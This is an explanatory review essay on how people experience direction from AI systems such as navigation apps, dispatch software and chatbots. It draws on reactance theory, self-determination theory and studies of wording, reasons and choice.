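# When an AI system tells people what to do: human autonomy and the feeling of being controlled

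## What it means to be directed by an AI system

A navigation app is probably the most familiar AI system that directs people. It calculates a route from the map and the traffic, plays the words "turn left", and leaves the steering to the driver. The driver may follow the instruction, ignore it, or follow it and resent it. *Surveilled and Directed* (Swaner, 2026) reports widespread concern among New York gig workers, who take short jobs through apps, about how those apps direct and control their work.

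A driver can believe that turning left is faster and still feel controlled by the app that tells her to do it, so the feeling does not depend only on the quality of the directions. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI, the study of how people use computers) have proposed several explanations. Each calls for a different remedy: gentler wording, better reasons, an easy way to overrule the app, or a change in who profits from the route.

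### The same two words in four situations

Suppose the driver is going to her sister's house and typed in the address herself. The instruction helps her get where she wants to go, and if she ignores it, she loses a few minutes while the app finds another route. If the instruction bothers her, the reason is probably its tone.

Now suppose she drives a delivery van and her employer chose the address. The phone gives the same directions, but whether she minds them may depend on what she thinks of the job. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2025), in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a trusted employer who shares the employees' goals and values and can support their autonomy while making clear demands.

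The employer may also penalize refusal. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) describes such penalties for people who do remote work, such as programming or teaching, through online platforms. The platforms rate workers on measures that include completion rates and response times, and workers who fall short can lose their accounts or their access to better-paid assignments. Under a similar scheme, the van driver can still go straight on at the junction, but she is penalized for it, so she may well turn left even when she knows a better road.

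In the last version, nobody threatens the driver, and the app's designers have left a second road off the screen because the first one passes a business that pays them. She feels no pressure and would say in a survey that she chose the road herself. But the designers made the choice for her by deciding which roads she could see. People can feel much more or much less controlled than they are.

### Control of the app and control by the app

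"Control" can mean how far the driver controls the app or how far the app controls the driver. In older interface design there was little need to separate the two, because someone who could make a word processor do what she wanted was in no danger of being controlled by it. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) cites Ben Shneiderman's 1985 advice to designers to "support internal locus of control", which refers to a person's sense that events depend on her own actions.

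Because a navigation app makes plans, a driver can have full control of the app and still let it determine nearly every move she makes. She may be able to avoid tolls, mute the voice or cancel the trip, yet follow each turn out of habit. Drivers cannot change an electronic road sign that recommends a detour, but they can ignore it. The most troubling case is a delivery driver who can neither change the route nor realistically refuse it.

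Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make a related distinction between losing control of an AI system and losing the ability to bring about what one wants. They observe that writers on AI often imply that the first leads to the second without making clear how. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and under this definition control comes in levels. A driver who follows forty instructions to reach her sister's house has given up control over the turns but still decides where she is going. A van driver who follows the same instructions for work may control neither the route nor the destination, because her employer decides both.

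The definition also helps with the missing road. Chin and colleagues hold that anyone in control needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The missing road interferes with the driver's sensing, so she decides competently but from a doctored map. One party can also lose control without another gaining it. If the app freezes at a junction in a strange city, the driver loses control of her trip, but nothing has taken control of her. The definition doesn't fully explain the *feeling* of being controlled, though, because it is based on goals and results, and people who complain of an app's control have often arrived where they wanted to go.

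### The terms

Researchers use words like "autonomy" and "agency" loosely. Bennett and colleagues reviewed 161 papers from 32 years of HCI research and found that authors often used the two interchangeably, for things as different as the feeling of having caused an event on a screen and the feeling that an outcome fits one's values. Few of the papers gave a specific definition. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of research on people who make things together with AI, distinguishes agency, the intentional starting of something, from control, the operational means of carrying it out.

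*Autonomy* is acting on motives and reasons that one endorses as one's own. It has roughly this meaning in self-determination theory, the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's theory of motivation, which counts autonomy among people's basic psychological needs. Autonomy in this sense does not require acting without help. A driver who wants to arrive soon and trusts the app's traffic data acts autonomously when she follows it, much like the employee with the trusted employer. *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions* (Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds a more demanding idea of autonomy as making an informed decision independently, after carefully evaluating all the options, which hardly any driver in traffic does, with or without an app.

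*Perceived autonomy* is how willingly and freely a person feels she acted. Researchers usually measure it with ratings. Sankaran and colleagues, whose eight everyday cases include a navigation system, ask people how strongly they agree with statements such as "The system let the user be in control of what they did." The driver with the missing road would agree strongly. Her perceived autonomy is high, but her actual autonomy is doubtful, because she might not endorse her reason for taking that road if she knew how she came to have it.

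*Sense of agency* is the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. In *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, Moore (2016) describes it as the feeling of "being in the driving seat" and warns that it can be mistaken. People who press the button at a pedestrian crossing feel that they have changed the lights, although a survey of New York crossings found that most of the buttons did nothing.

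Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, divides the sense of agency into three levels: deciding, moving, and bringing about an outcome. A driver who follows a navigation app still turns the wheel and gets herself to her destination, but she may not feel that she picked the road. Kong argues that researchers have mostly studied outcomes, have given less attention to movement, and have almost never measured the sense of having decided, the level where generative AI can most easily intervene. Glawe and colleagues note that it is an open question whether a person needs a sense of agency to feel autonomous. A taxi passenger may travel willingly without steering or choosing the road, but she did decide to take the taxi, so the answer may differ between Kong's levels.

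*Perceived controllability* is how far a person believes she can steer, correct, refuse or stop the system. The driver has it if she expects the system to give her a new route, without penalty, when she misses a turn. Like the feeling at the crossing, this belief can be false. For example, a setting labelled "avoid tolls" might have no effect on the route.

*Reactance* is the anger and counter-arguing that arise when a person feels a threat to a freedom. For example, a driver hears her navigation app say "you must turn left now", gets angry, and drives straight on only because the app told her to turn. Researchers tend to measure the felt threat separately from the reaction. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a study of health messages, measures the threat with four statements, which cover a threatened freedom to choose, manipulation, pressure, and whether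 the message "tried to make a decision for me". A high average across the four therefore doesn't show which of these the person objected to.

*Coercion* is getting someone to act by threatening to make the alternatives worse than they would otherwise be. The standard example is the robber's "your money or your life", and the van driver who turns left to protect her pay is a harder case. Kiener's *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry on the philosophical debate, describes a similar case in which an employer tells a worker to do the job or lose it. Some philosophers deny that this is coercion, because the employer is entitled to make the demand. The missing road involves no threat, so it belongs under *manipulation*, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often without her noticing.

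### Telling, showing and supporting

An agent, meaning an AI system or robot that plans and acts, can help in ways other than giving instructions. *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2021) compares three designs. To illustrate them, suppose the app is an agent that drives a second van, and the driver has to hand over a load to it at either a north or a south depot. The driver heads north, unaware of roadworks that make the south depot much quicker.

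A *supportive agent* infers where she is going and helps with the plan she already has, so its van goes north too, and the handover is late. An agent that gives *explicit guidance* states or displays what she should do, for example by showing "go to the south depot" on her screen. An agent that gives *implicit guidance* acts so that she can infer the better plan without an instruction. Its van turns south early, she sees this on her map, and she changes course.

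Nakahashi and Yamada build the difference into the model of the person from which each agent plans. The supportive agent's model has a person whose target stays fixed whatever the agent does. The explicit agent's model has a person who aims at the best target, which the agent has calculated from the starting position. In the implicit agent's model, the person watches the agent move and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence:

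P(target | move) ∝ P(target) × P(move | target)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The left side is how likely the driver thinks it is, after seeing the van turn, that the van is heading for a given depot. The right side multiplies her earlier estimate by the chance that a van heading for that depot would have turned that way. In the model, that chance rises exponentially with how well the turn helps the van reach that depot. A turn that would be foolish on the way north is therefore strong evidence that the van is heading south, and the agent can choose its moves partly to influence what she concludes.

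An agent that only supports a person's plan cannot correct a bad one. Explicit guidance can, but Nakahashi and Yamada warn that too much of it may make people lose their sense of control over their decisions, "in other words, their autonomy". This equates the two too quickly, since a driver who gladly follows good directions has handed over some decisions but still acts on reasons she endorses. Nakahashi and Yamada expect implicit guidance to do better because the person discards the poor plan herself, and they tested this with a pursuit game. They also acknowledge that, technically, a move that reveals the target is equivalent to showing it outright.

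A sceptic could go further and liken implicit guidance to the missing road, since in both cases someone arranges what the driver sees so that she reaches a chosen conclusion by herself. One difference is that she can see the van turn, so she can wonder why it went south and check, which she can't do with a road she has never seen.

### Where AI systems give directions

Drivers are a small part of the population that software directs or advises. Dispatch software sends couriers and taxi drivers to their next address, warehouse software sends pickers to the next shelf, and chatbots advise people about illness, money and quarrels. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) covers paid work, using a survey representative of the working-age population in every member state. Software automatically sets the shifts or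 rosters of 24% of EU workers and allocates tasks to 21% (40% in Poland). Automated direction is most common in transport. The survey includes software that doesn't use AI, so these figures overstate how many workers take direction from AI.

Agents have also begun to manage workers. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent named Luna had hired two full-time workers for a San Francisco shop, though their formal employer is Andon Labs. Perrigo (2026) reported in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* that Anthropic's model Claude had managed the staff of a San Francisco store and dismissed one of them.

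### Five accounts of the feeling

Reactance theorists hold that a navigation app's command, such as "you must turn left", threatens a freedom the driver believed she had, and that she gets angry in defence of it. Self-determination theorists blame pressure without reasons, so on their account a firm instruction need not do harm if it has a good reason behind it. Researchers who study the sense of agency suspect that a turn made on instruction feels less like the driver's own, however polite the instruction is. Another view is that she minds because she lacks the power to correct, refuse or stop the app, and that with that power she could accept almost any instruction. Philosophers of coercion and manipulation add that the feeling of being controlled is sometimes accurate, because someone is threatening her or bypassing her judgement.

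These accounts disagree about implicit guidance. If the command causes the problem, removing the command should solve it. But if the problem is that the decision came from elsewhere, or that the driver cannot stop the system, an agent that guides her without giving commands doesn't solve it and may make it harder to notice. The accounts also disagree about whether it matters that a machine gives the directions. The penalty for going straight on is the same for the van driver whether software or a supervisor imposes it, but her anger may depend on which of them she thinks she is defying. Finally, they disagree about whether the usual ratings measure autonomy at all, since the driver with the missing road would give her app the top rating.

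## The view that a command threatens a freedom

Jack Brehm, the American psychologist who proposed reactance theory in 1966, assumed that people believe they are free to do certain things. Reactance is the motivation to regain one of those freedoms when something threatens it. A navigation app's command can threaten a driver's freedom to choose a road even if the app picks the better one, so the theory can explain why people resent good advice.

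### What counts as a freedom

Brehm had specific freedoms in mind. The journal editorial *New Directions in Reactance Research* points out that reactance theorists do not think people feel free in every situation. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, describe freedoms as things a person has done before, can do now or could do later, provided she knows about the option and feels capable of taking it. So a driver who has never heard of a road that her app's designers left off the map has no freedom, in Brehm's sense, to take it, and she feels no reactance.

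For a command to threaten a freedom, the person must also have expected some say. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, held that people react to losing a freedom, not to restriction itself. They therefore gave their subjects, 99 women students at Duke University, some hope of influence before restricting anyone. Each student expected to write essays on five issues, starting with federal aid to church-run schools. She believed that a partner in another room would choose the side they would both argue, perhaps after asking what she preferred. In fact the experimenters wrote the partner's notes. One group received a courteous note: "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you." The others received a blunt one: "I've decided we will both agree with this." Every note assigned the student the side she already favoured.

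Sensenig and Brehm then measured each student's opinion again on a 31-point scale. Students with the courteous note had moved 1.37 points further towards their own side. Students with the blunt note who expected to choose for themselves on the other four essays had moved back by 0.27, which did not differ reliably from the courteous group. Students who had the same blunt note and expected four more like it had moved back by 4.17, even though the note had ordered them to argue for their own side. They rated the partner about as likable and competent as the other students did, so dislike is a poor explanation for the shift. The groups were small, about 30 students each, and changes in the last group varied widely. Still, the result matters for AI agents, because a navigation app's first instruction also implies many more.

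Brehm proposed that reactance is stronger when the freedom is more important, when a larger share of a person's freedoms is under threat, and when the freedom has no substitute. There is less evidence for these claims than one might expect after sixty years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study that supports the claim about shares and one that doesn't. Heatherly, Baker and Canfield (2023) examined importance in *Don't touch that dial*. They asked 500 Americans how strongly they felt about keeping their homes within a preferred temperature range, then showed them a notification from an imaginary smart thermostat. The answers were almost unrelated to felt threat (a correlation of .05) and weakly related to anger (.10). Perhaps few people care enough about two degrees in an imaginary house for importance to have a measurable effect.

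Researchers have better evidence that a harsher threat produces more reactance, and that people resist more when they sense that someone is trying to persuade them. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that a controlling message provoked the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand, while people who felt uncertain reacted the same way to controlling and supportive messages. If that holds for navigation, a driver should mind a blunt app less when she is lost in a strange city than when she is driving home from work.

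The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing, which researchers call the boomerang effect. People may also encourage others to do it, criticize whoever made the threat, or come to find the forbidden thing more attractive. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that if none of this works, people may stop feeling reactance and feel defeated instead. Low reactance among couriers who take orders from dispatch software could therefore mean either that they accept the orders or that they have given up.

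### From wording to refusal

Brehm thought that nobody could measure reactance itself, so early researchers inferred it from what people did next. In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a way to measure it. They compared four models, in which reactance was counter-arguing, anger, both as separate processes, or a mixture of the two. The mixture fitted best. In this "intertwined" model, if a driver fumes at her app while thinking of reasons it must be wrong, she is having one reaction, and researchers usually combine her anger and negative thoughts into one score. They treat felt threat as an earlier step, so that wording leads to felt threat, then reactance, then refusal.

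*Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) estimates each link. In April 2021, 190 Americans who had not finished their COVID-19 vaccinations saw a post that seemed to come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Some read "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine when you are eligible", while others read a version with "MUST" in capitals and an exclamation mark. The forceful wording raised felt threat by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of felt threat went with 0.47 more reactance, and each extra unit of reactance went with an attitude to vaccination that was 0.54 points less favourable. Multiplying the three estimates (0.94 × 0.47 × −0.54) gives a change in attitude of about −0.24 points.

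People were randomly assigned to a wording, so there is strong evidence that the wording affected how threatened they felt. The evidence for the later steps is weaker because people answered all the questions in one sitting. Someone who already distrusted the vaccine may have become angry at the post for that reason, in which case the attitude caused some of the reactance rather than resulting from it.

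### How large the effects are

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Freedom-threatening language produced more reactance than milder wording (r = .20), with similar effects on anger (r = .21) and negative thoughts (r = .17). Whether a message stressed gains or losses made no difference. Hong Kong Baptist University's summary, *Ditch the directives*, adds that reactance was stronger when messages were text-only rather than in richer media such as video, and when they concerned something people do repeatedly. Chatbots often give written advice about habits.

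An r of .20 means that wording accounts for 4% of the variation in reactance between people, since .20 squared is .04. With groups of equal size it corresponds to

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.40 / 0.98 ≈ 0.41

where d is the gap between the two group averages in standard deviations. If one picked a person at random from each group, the one who had read the forceful version would show more reactance about 61 times in 100. That is a modest effect but a real one.

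The effect on persuasion looks much smaller. Li and Shi found that angrier people were less persuaded (r = −.23), so the loss of persuasion through anger is roughly .21 × −.23, or about −.05. In the same comparison of two random people, the one who read the milder message would be more persuaded about 53 times in 100.

That product is rough, as the full sum shows:

total effect of wording on persuasion = (a × b) + c

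Here *a* is the effect of wording on anger, *b* is the effect of anger on persuasion among people who read the same wording, and *c* is everything that wording does by other routes. Li and Shi's −.23 is a correlation, so it is an imperfect estimate of *b*. People who already opposed the advice tend to be both angrier and harder to persuade, which exaggerates the effect of anger, while imprecise questionnaires make correlations look weaker. The two figures also come from different sets of results. Most importantly, the product leaves out *c*, and a command might persuade people by sounding urgent or being easy to understand. According to the university's summary, forceful language drives audiences to do the opposite of what a message asks, but average effects of this size don't show that most people, or even many, do so.

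*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 people. The results broadly fit the theory but varied a great deal from study to study, and participants' age and gender accounted for some of the variation. In *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), the link from wording to felt threat held up, and the link from reactance to persuasion was consistent but weak. The number of threatening features in a message, such as imperatives, exclamation marks and explicit denials of choice, did not predict how strongly people reacted. Many of the experiments changed several of these features at once, so it's hard to know which ones cause the reaction.

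### Three chatbots that correct people

Most of this evidence comes from leaflets, posts and adverts. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested the theory with a chatbot. They asked 158 Americans to imagine intending to do something against good advice, such as having a fast-food dinner despite a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Each person typed the intention to the chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate a correction of one or two sentences. Everyone did this twice, once for a choice that affected mainly themselves (diet, sleep or money) and once for a choice that affected society (travel, water use or voting). The chatbot kept the same style both times.

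The direct chatbot gave corrections such as "You should not buy a new larger television" and then said what to do instead. The polite one used phrases such as "I respect your choice, but have you considered", followed by a suggestion. The third used what Cox and colleagues call *verbal leakage*, in which the chatbot seems to let a disapproving remark slip out, with an "um" or an "oh", before switching to something milder. People then rated the message from 1 to 7 and described in their own words how it had affected their intention.

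| Chatbot | Felt threat to freedom | Anger | Surprise | Persuasiveness | No effect on intention | Would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.75 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 52% | 11% |
| Polite | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 3.44 | 27% | 33% |
| Verbal leakage | 2.83 | 2.39 | 2.52 | 3.00 | 40% | 22% |

The polite chatbot did better than the direct one on almost every measure relevant to reactance theory. People felt more threatened by the direct chatbot, and the gap (d = 0.77) is nearly twice the average effect of wording on reactance in Li and Shi's meta-analysis. Some people reacted to the direct chatbot as Brehm would have predicted. One wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", despite knowing that the advice was correct, and wrote "I don't want a technological parent". But the average rating of felt threat was below the middle of the scale even for the direct chatbot,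 so most people in that group probably did not feel much threat.

Many people called the polite chatbot bland or generic, and some said they would forget its advice or wished it had been firmer. Cox and colleagues did not use a boredom scale, so the evidence that the chatbot was boring comes from these comments and the low surprise ratings. The polite chatbot was still the most persuasive in a single short exchange. Boredom could matter more over months of use, when people might stop reading the messages, but the experiment was too short to show this.

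People in the experiment were told which intention to have, so the chatbot was correcting a character's dinner and not their own. This could have weakened reactance, because they had nothing to lose, or increased the reactance they reported, because defying an imaginary adviser had no consequences. The comparison also mixes tone with reasons. Cox and colleagues told the direct chatbot that it need not add reasoning, while the other two were free to mention, for instance, that a meal would be healthier. They reply that people's comments were about style and not content. Even so, the result fits the view that people object to pressure without reasons as well as it fits reactance theory.

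Cox and colleagues' tests also overstate the certainty of the findings. Each person gave two sets of ratings, and the tests treat the resulting 316 sets as independent. Two ratings from one person tend to be similar, so they provide less information than ratings from two people. At worst, if everyone had given identical ratings both times, the F statistics that compare the chatbots (larger values mean stronger evidence of a difference) should be half the size. The F for felt threat would fall from 23.9 to about 12, still far above the 3.1 or so needed for significance with 158 people. The F printed for persuasiveness, 35.8, is about twice what the group averages and standard deviations imply, but half of the corrected figure of about 17 would also be significant. The advantage of politeness would therefore remain significant, but smaller differences may not, such as the higher persuasiveness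 of verbal leakage compared with the direct style.

### Softening a directive

Designers can give a reason for a command. Heatherly and colleagues varied whether the thermostat's notification included the weather outside. When the new temperature was two degrees below a person's preferred range, people who saw the weather rated their willingness to accept it at 3.46 out of 5, against 2.82 for people who didn't. They were also less angry. Their willingness was close to that of people whose new temperature was within their range, who rated it at about 3.7. Yet the notification gave only the temperature, humidity and wind speed, without explaining why any of these called for a colder house. A little information may be enough to make a change look justified, which helps designers but is slightly worrying for users.

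Another remedy is to add that the person is free to refuse. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which people found a direct request less threatening when it ended with a reminder that they were free to choose, and complied with it more often than with a direct or a polite request alone. According to *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, such postscripts help mainly when the wording before them is forceful, which makes sense because a mild suggestion does little to threaten freedom. The reminder is honest only if the person really can refuse. If a dispatch app displayed "the choice is yours" to a courier and then lowered her rating for choosing wrongly, the message might reduce her reactance, but it would do so by misinforming her.

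Offering options changes the situation as well as the wording. Heatherly and colleagues describe a three-month trial of a thermostat that learned people's habits and then let them pick one of three schedules. It used an estimated 12.4% less energy than a Nest thermostat, which offered no such choice. The comparison shows that offering a choice need not reduce performance, but the energy saving doesn't measure whether people felt freer. Rosenberg and colleagues mention a similar finding from therapy: students who chose their own treatment rated it as more valuable and effective than students who were assigned one.

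Jokes are less dependable. The vaccination experiment also tested a line telling readers that if they had survived the arcade ball pit as children, they need not worry about what was in the vaccine. The funnier people found the joke, the less reactance they felt, but it also raised reactance in another way, by about twice as much as its humor lowered it. Cox and colleagues hoped verbal leakage might soften a correction, but people felt as much threat from it as from the direct style. They suggest letting people choose in advance between a blunt coach and a gentle assistant, reasoning that people resist an assertive agent less when they expect one, but they did not test this.

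### The case for plain directives

Some defenders of plain directives argue that clarity is worth some irritation. A driver fifty metres from a junction needs a short instruction such as "turn left", and someone whose chatbot has detected signs of a stroke needs to be told at once to call an ambulance. In their view, the theory shows that people dislike commands, but not that commands fail.

*You Must Stay at Home!* (Krpan and Dolan, 2021) provides the best evidence for this view. In its largest experiment, 1,969 people in Britain chose a COVID-19 recommendation they could follow better, such as washing their hands often. One group then read that they absolutely must follow it under every circumstance. Another was asked to do their best and reminded that they were not obliged to, and a third read nothing more. People who read the command felt much more threatened than those who read the request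 (4.51 against 2.91 on a seven-point scale) and were angrier at the message. But they also intended to comply more than the group that read nothing more (5.74 against 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 10).

These results show the same opposing effects as the meta-analyses. Felt threat lowered intentions by about 0.51 and anger at the message lowered them by about 0.38, but the command raised them by about 1.50 in other ways, probably by prompting people to act. Intentions were higher still after the polite request, at 6.38. Some of that advantage may have come from a difference in procedure. Krpan and Dolan asked people in this group whether they intended to comply, which invites a small promise, while people who read the command only had to confirm that they had understood it.

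The wording made much less difference to reported behaviour than to intentions. On the third day, Krpan and Dolan asked people how often they had followed their chosen recommendation. On a scale from 0 to 4, the averages were 1.83 after the command, 2.04 after the request and 1.87 after no message, and none of the differences was significant after correction for the number of tests. Heatherly and colleagues similarly found that "must" raised felt threat and anger in the thermostat study, but people were about as willing to accept the new temperature as after "might".

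A directive can also be plain without "must". In an earlier experiment with 252 people, Heatherly (2021, *The role of psychological reactance in smart home energy management systems*) found that "you should change your thermostat setting" felt no more threatening than "you might want to". Everyone had seen the weather, and Heatherly suspected that having this reason for the change had kept reactance low. The next experiment withheld the weather from some people, but it also replaced "should" with "must". People who did see the weather still felt clearly more threatened by "must" than by "might", about 2.9 against 2.1 on a five-point scale, so the stronger word probably explains more of the difference between the two experiments than the missing reason does. Even "your thermostat setting will be changed", which leaves the person no part in the decision, did not feel reliably more threatening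 than "might".

The people in these experiments received only one or two commands. A courier can receive hundreds in a week from an app. She may get used to them, or each one may annoy her more because she knows that others will follow, as seems to have happened with Sensenig and Brehm's students.

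## The view that pressure, not direction, takes autonomy away

A courier who receives hundreds of instructions a week may not mind them if she agrees with them. Self-determination theorists hold that people resent pressure, and that someone who sees the point of an instruction can follow it as willingly as if she had thought of it herself.

### A need to act willingly

Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, argue that everyone has three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (connection to other people). They identify these needs by how people fare with and without them, just as we know that plants need water because they flourish with it and wilt without it. A person can therefore suffer from a lack of autonomy without valuing autonomy at all.

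Self-determination theory treats autonomy as a basic psychological need, but not independence. *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* (Deci and Ryan, 1987) distinguishes acting autonomously from merely acting on purpose. Someone desperate for approval and an anorexic person who refuses food both act on purpose, but they feel compelled. A patient who follows a therapist's suggestion out of deference isn't acting autonomously either, but he would be if he came to see the same suggestion as his own solution.

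Deci and Ryan also use "choice" differently from Brehm, who meant a decision among options. For Deci and Ryan, a person chooses an action when she fully endorses it, so a driver can be on a road by choice even if it has no turnings.

### Reasons for turning left

Self-determination theorists place motives on a scale from controlled to autonomous. Suppose several drivers hear "turn left" at the same junction and all obey.

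A van driver who turns because her employer penalizes detours is under *external regulation*. A nervous driver faces no penalty but would feel guilty or foolish if she ignored the app and got stuck in traffic. She now puts the pressure on herself, which is *introjection*. A driver who wants to arrive soon and trusts the traffic data accepts the purpose of the turn, which is *identification*. If the turn also fits her wider values, perhaps because she has promised to be on time and cares about keeping promises, the theorists call this *integration*. A driver who turns because she enjoys unfamiliar roads has *intrinsic motivation*.

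The theorists usually count penalties and guilt as controlled motives and the rest as autonomous. A driver who goes straight only because the app told her to turn left is also controlled. Deci and Ryan group defiance with compliance, presumably because the app still determines what she does. They have a separate category, amotivation, for people who behave helplessly, which may describe the couriers who have stopped resisting because they have given up.

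People can move along the scale. Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994) argue in *Facilitating Internalization* that people are inclined to adopt the reasons for activities that are uninteresting but important, such as most of what apps tell people to do. This can go well (integration) or badly (introjection). An employer who checks only whether couriers obey can't tell which has happened.

### Supportive and controlling styles

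Deci and Ryan reviewed experiments on intrinsic motivation to find out which events people experience as controlling. Researchers gave people an interesting activity, added something such as a reward, then removed it and looked at how willing people were to continue. People lost interest in puzzles that they had solved to avoid an unpleasant noise. Deadlines, surveillance and evaluation, even when favourable, had a similar effect. Payment for doing the task reliably reduced interest, while payment that didn't depend on doing the task was the least harmful kind.

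A dispatch app can pay by the delivery, set a time limit, track the courier's position and rate her work. On this view, politer instructions would leave these pressures in place. But few people deliver parcels for fun, so the courier may have little intrinsic motivation to lose. Whether she can accept the reasons for the work probably matters more.

Offering people a choice increased their motivation in the experiments. In one, college students who chose which puzzles to do and how long to spend on each were more motivated afterwards than students who had no choice about either. Deci and Ryan observe that researchers have found more ways to control people than to support their autonomy. They think this makes sense because autonomy, unlike control, has to come from the person herself.

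Deci, Eghrari and colleagues tested three kinds of support for dull but important activities: a meaningful reason, an acknowledgement of the person's feelings, and a sense of choice. According to *Facilitating Internalization*, all three helped people keep doing the activity of their own accord. People tended to integrate the reason when the setting supported self-determination and to introject it when it didn't.

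A navigation app could follow this advice with a message such as "The bridge is closed, so turning left saves about ten minutes. It's a slow road, and you can still go straight on." This message includes a reason and the drawback, and it leaves the driver a choice without pressuring her. A controlling version would be "You must turn left. You have already ignored two instructions."

An agent can also be controlling without being rude. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a chatbot meant to help people reflect on a decision, describes what such pressure would look like, with the chatbot repeatedly asking the person to choose, endorsing options while asking, and asking again when she hesitated. Self-determination theorists expect people to hold a choice less firmly if they made it under such pressure. *Conceptualising an Initial Design Space for Guidance in Digital Physical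 Activity Support* (2026) similarly treats timing and persistence, as well as tone, as factors in whether exercise advice feels controlling.

### Where the theory parts from reactance theory

Reactance theorists expect a firm instruction to threaten a freedom, and they think a good reason may soften the threat but doesn't remove its cause. Self-determination theorists expect the same instruction to feel acceptable if the person endorses the reason for it and nobody is pressuring her.

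The thermostat experiment by Heatherly and colleagues comes close to testing this view. Even people who saw weather information felt more threatened by "must" than by "might", which favours reactance theory. A self-determination theorist could reply that humidity and wind speed are a weak reason to keep a house colder, and that "must" is itself pressure. The dispute is then about whether a plain "turn left" counts as pressure.

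The theory is hard to refute on this point. Deci and Ryan hold that an event affects people through the meaning they give it, so the same deadline can guide one courier and threaten another. If an instruction with a good reason annoys someone, a theorist can always say that she took it as controlling. Deci and Ryan guard against this partly by classifying events by their average effect on intrinsic motivation. Researchers who test an app need a similar check, so that they don't infer pressure from the same annoyance that the pressure is supposed to explain.

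### A reason for the route

Sankaran and colleagues tested whether reasons help when an app gives the advice. They showed 328 people short films of someone using eight invented apps, some of which resembled Netflix, Gmail and Twitter. Half saw versions that explained why the app made its suggestions. Half of each group also saw a brain icon and a note that the app was analysing data, which drew attention to the AI. After each film, people rated five statements about autonomy and five about reactance from 1 to 5.

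Across all eight apps, explanations raised perceived autonomy by less than a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance. Drawing attention to the AI made no overall difference either, though the cue was weak, and people who didn't see it were almost as likely to think the apps used AI. The effects varied widely between apps, as the table shows for four of them. Its last two columns give the change in points when the app gave an explanation.

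| App | Perceived autonomy | Reactance | Autonomy with explanation | Reactance with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness coach | 3.88 | 2.57 | −0.14 | +0.12 |
| Car navigation | 3.81 | 2.58 | +0.52 | −0.36 |
| Thermostat | 3.48 | 2.71 | −0.20 | +0.26 |
| Social media feed | 3.32 | 3.11 | −0.06 | +0.14 |

Only three of these changes were significant after Sankaran and colleagues corrected for testing eight apps: the gain in autonomy and the fall in reactance for navigation, and the rise in reactance to the thermostat. The gain in autonomy is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is substantial. The fall in reactance accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, roughly the same as the average effect of wording in Li and Shi's meta-analysis.

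Sankaran and colleagues suggest that reasons matter most when a person must act on advice at once and live with the result. That fits the navigation app, but they describe the thermostat the same way, and its explanation backfired. One of the statements they used to measure reactance was that the system might irritate the user by pointing out the obvious. An explanation from the thermostat could make people agree more with that statement without threatening their freedom. The thermostat had also already changed the temperature, so the user had nothing left to decide when the explanation came.

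Another possibility is that the explanations were the wrong kind of reason. Deci, Eghrari and colleagues meant a reason for the person to do something, but Sankaran and colleagues' apps explained why the system had produced its output. In navigation the two usually coincide, because "the road is closed" both explains the suggestion and gives the driver a reason to follow it. In a social media feed they can differ, because knowing that the feed selects posts based on her past behaviour gives a user no reason to want the other posts hidden. Viewers complained that the feed was invasive, that it restricted them to certain topics, and that they didn't know what it did with personal data. Even so, reactance to the feed was only just above the middle of the scale.

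Participants in this experiment rated how a filmed user might feel and received no directions themselves. Most were men, and more than half were under 25. The navigation result is encouraging for the theory, but someone who has just missed a turn may judge an explanation differently.

### Supportive robots

Robot designers have tried the theory's advice more directly. The best result in Glawe and colleagues' review of 22 studies comes from an educational game for children with diabetes. A small humanoid robot let the children continue or pause, acknowledged their mood, and used scenarios relevant to their lives. Children who played with this version reported more autonomy. The robot also supported their competence and their sense of connection, so the experiment can't show which behaviour helped.

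Other robots had less effect on autonomy. A tutoring robot that explained why an answer was wrong produced only a slight rise, which could have been due to chance. In adult education, a robot that answered questions, offered videos and let people skip questions made no difference. With a learning-companion robot, offering choice alone had no discernible effect on how people saw the robot, and a full set of supportive behaviours had no discernible effect on their autonomy. Participants had only watched videos of the companion, so they may have had little to feel autonomous about.

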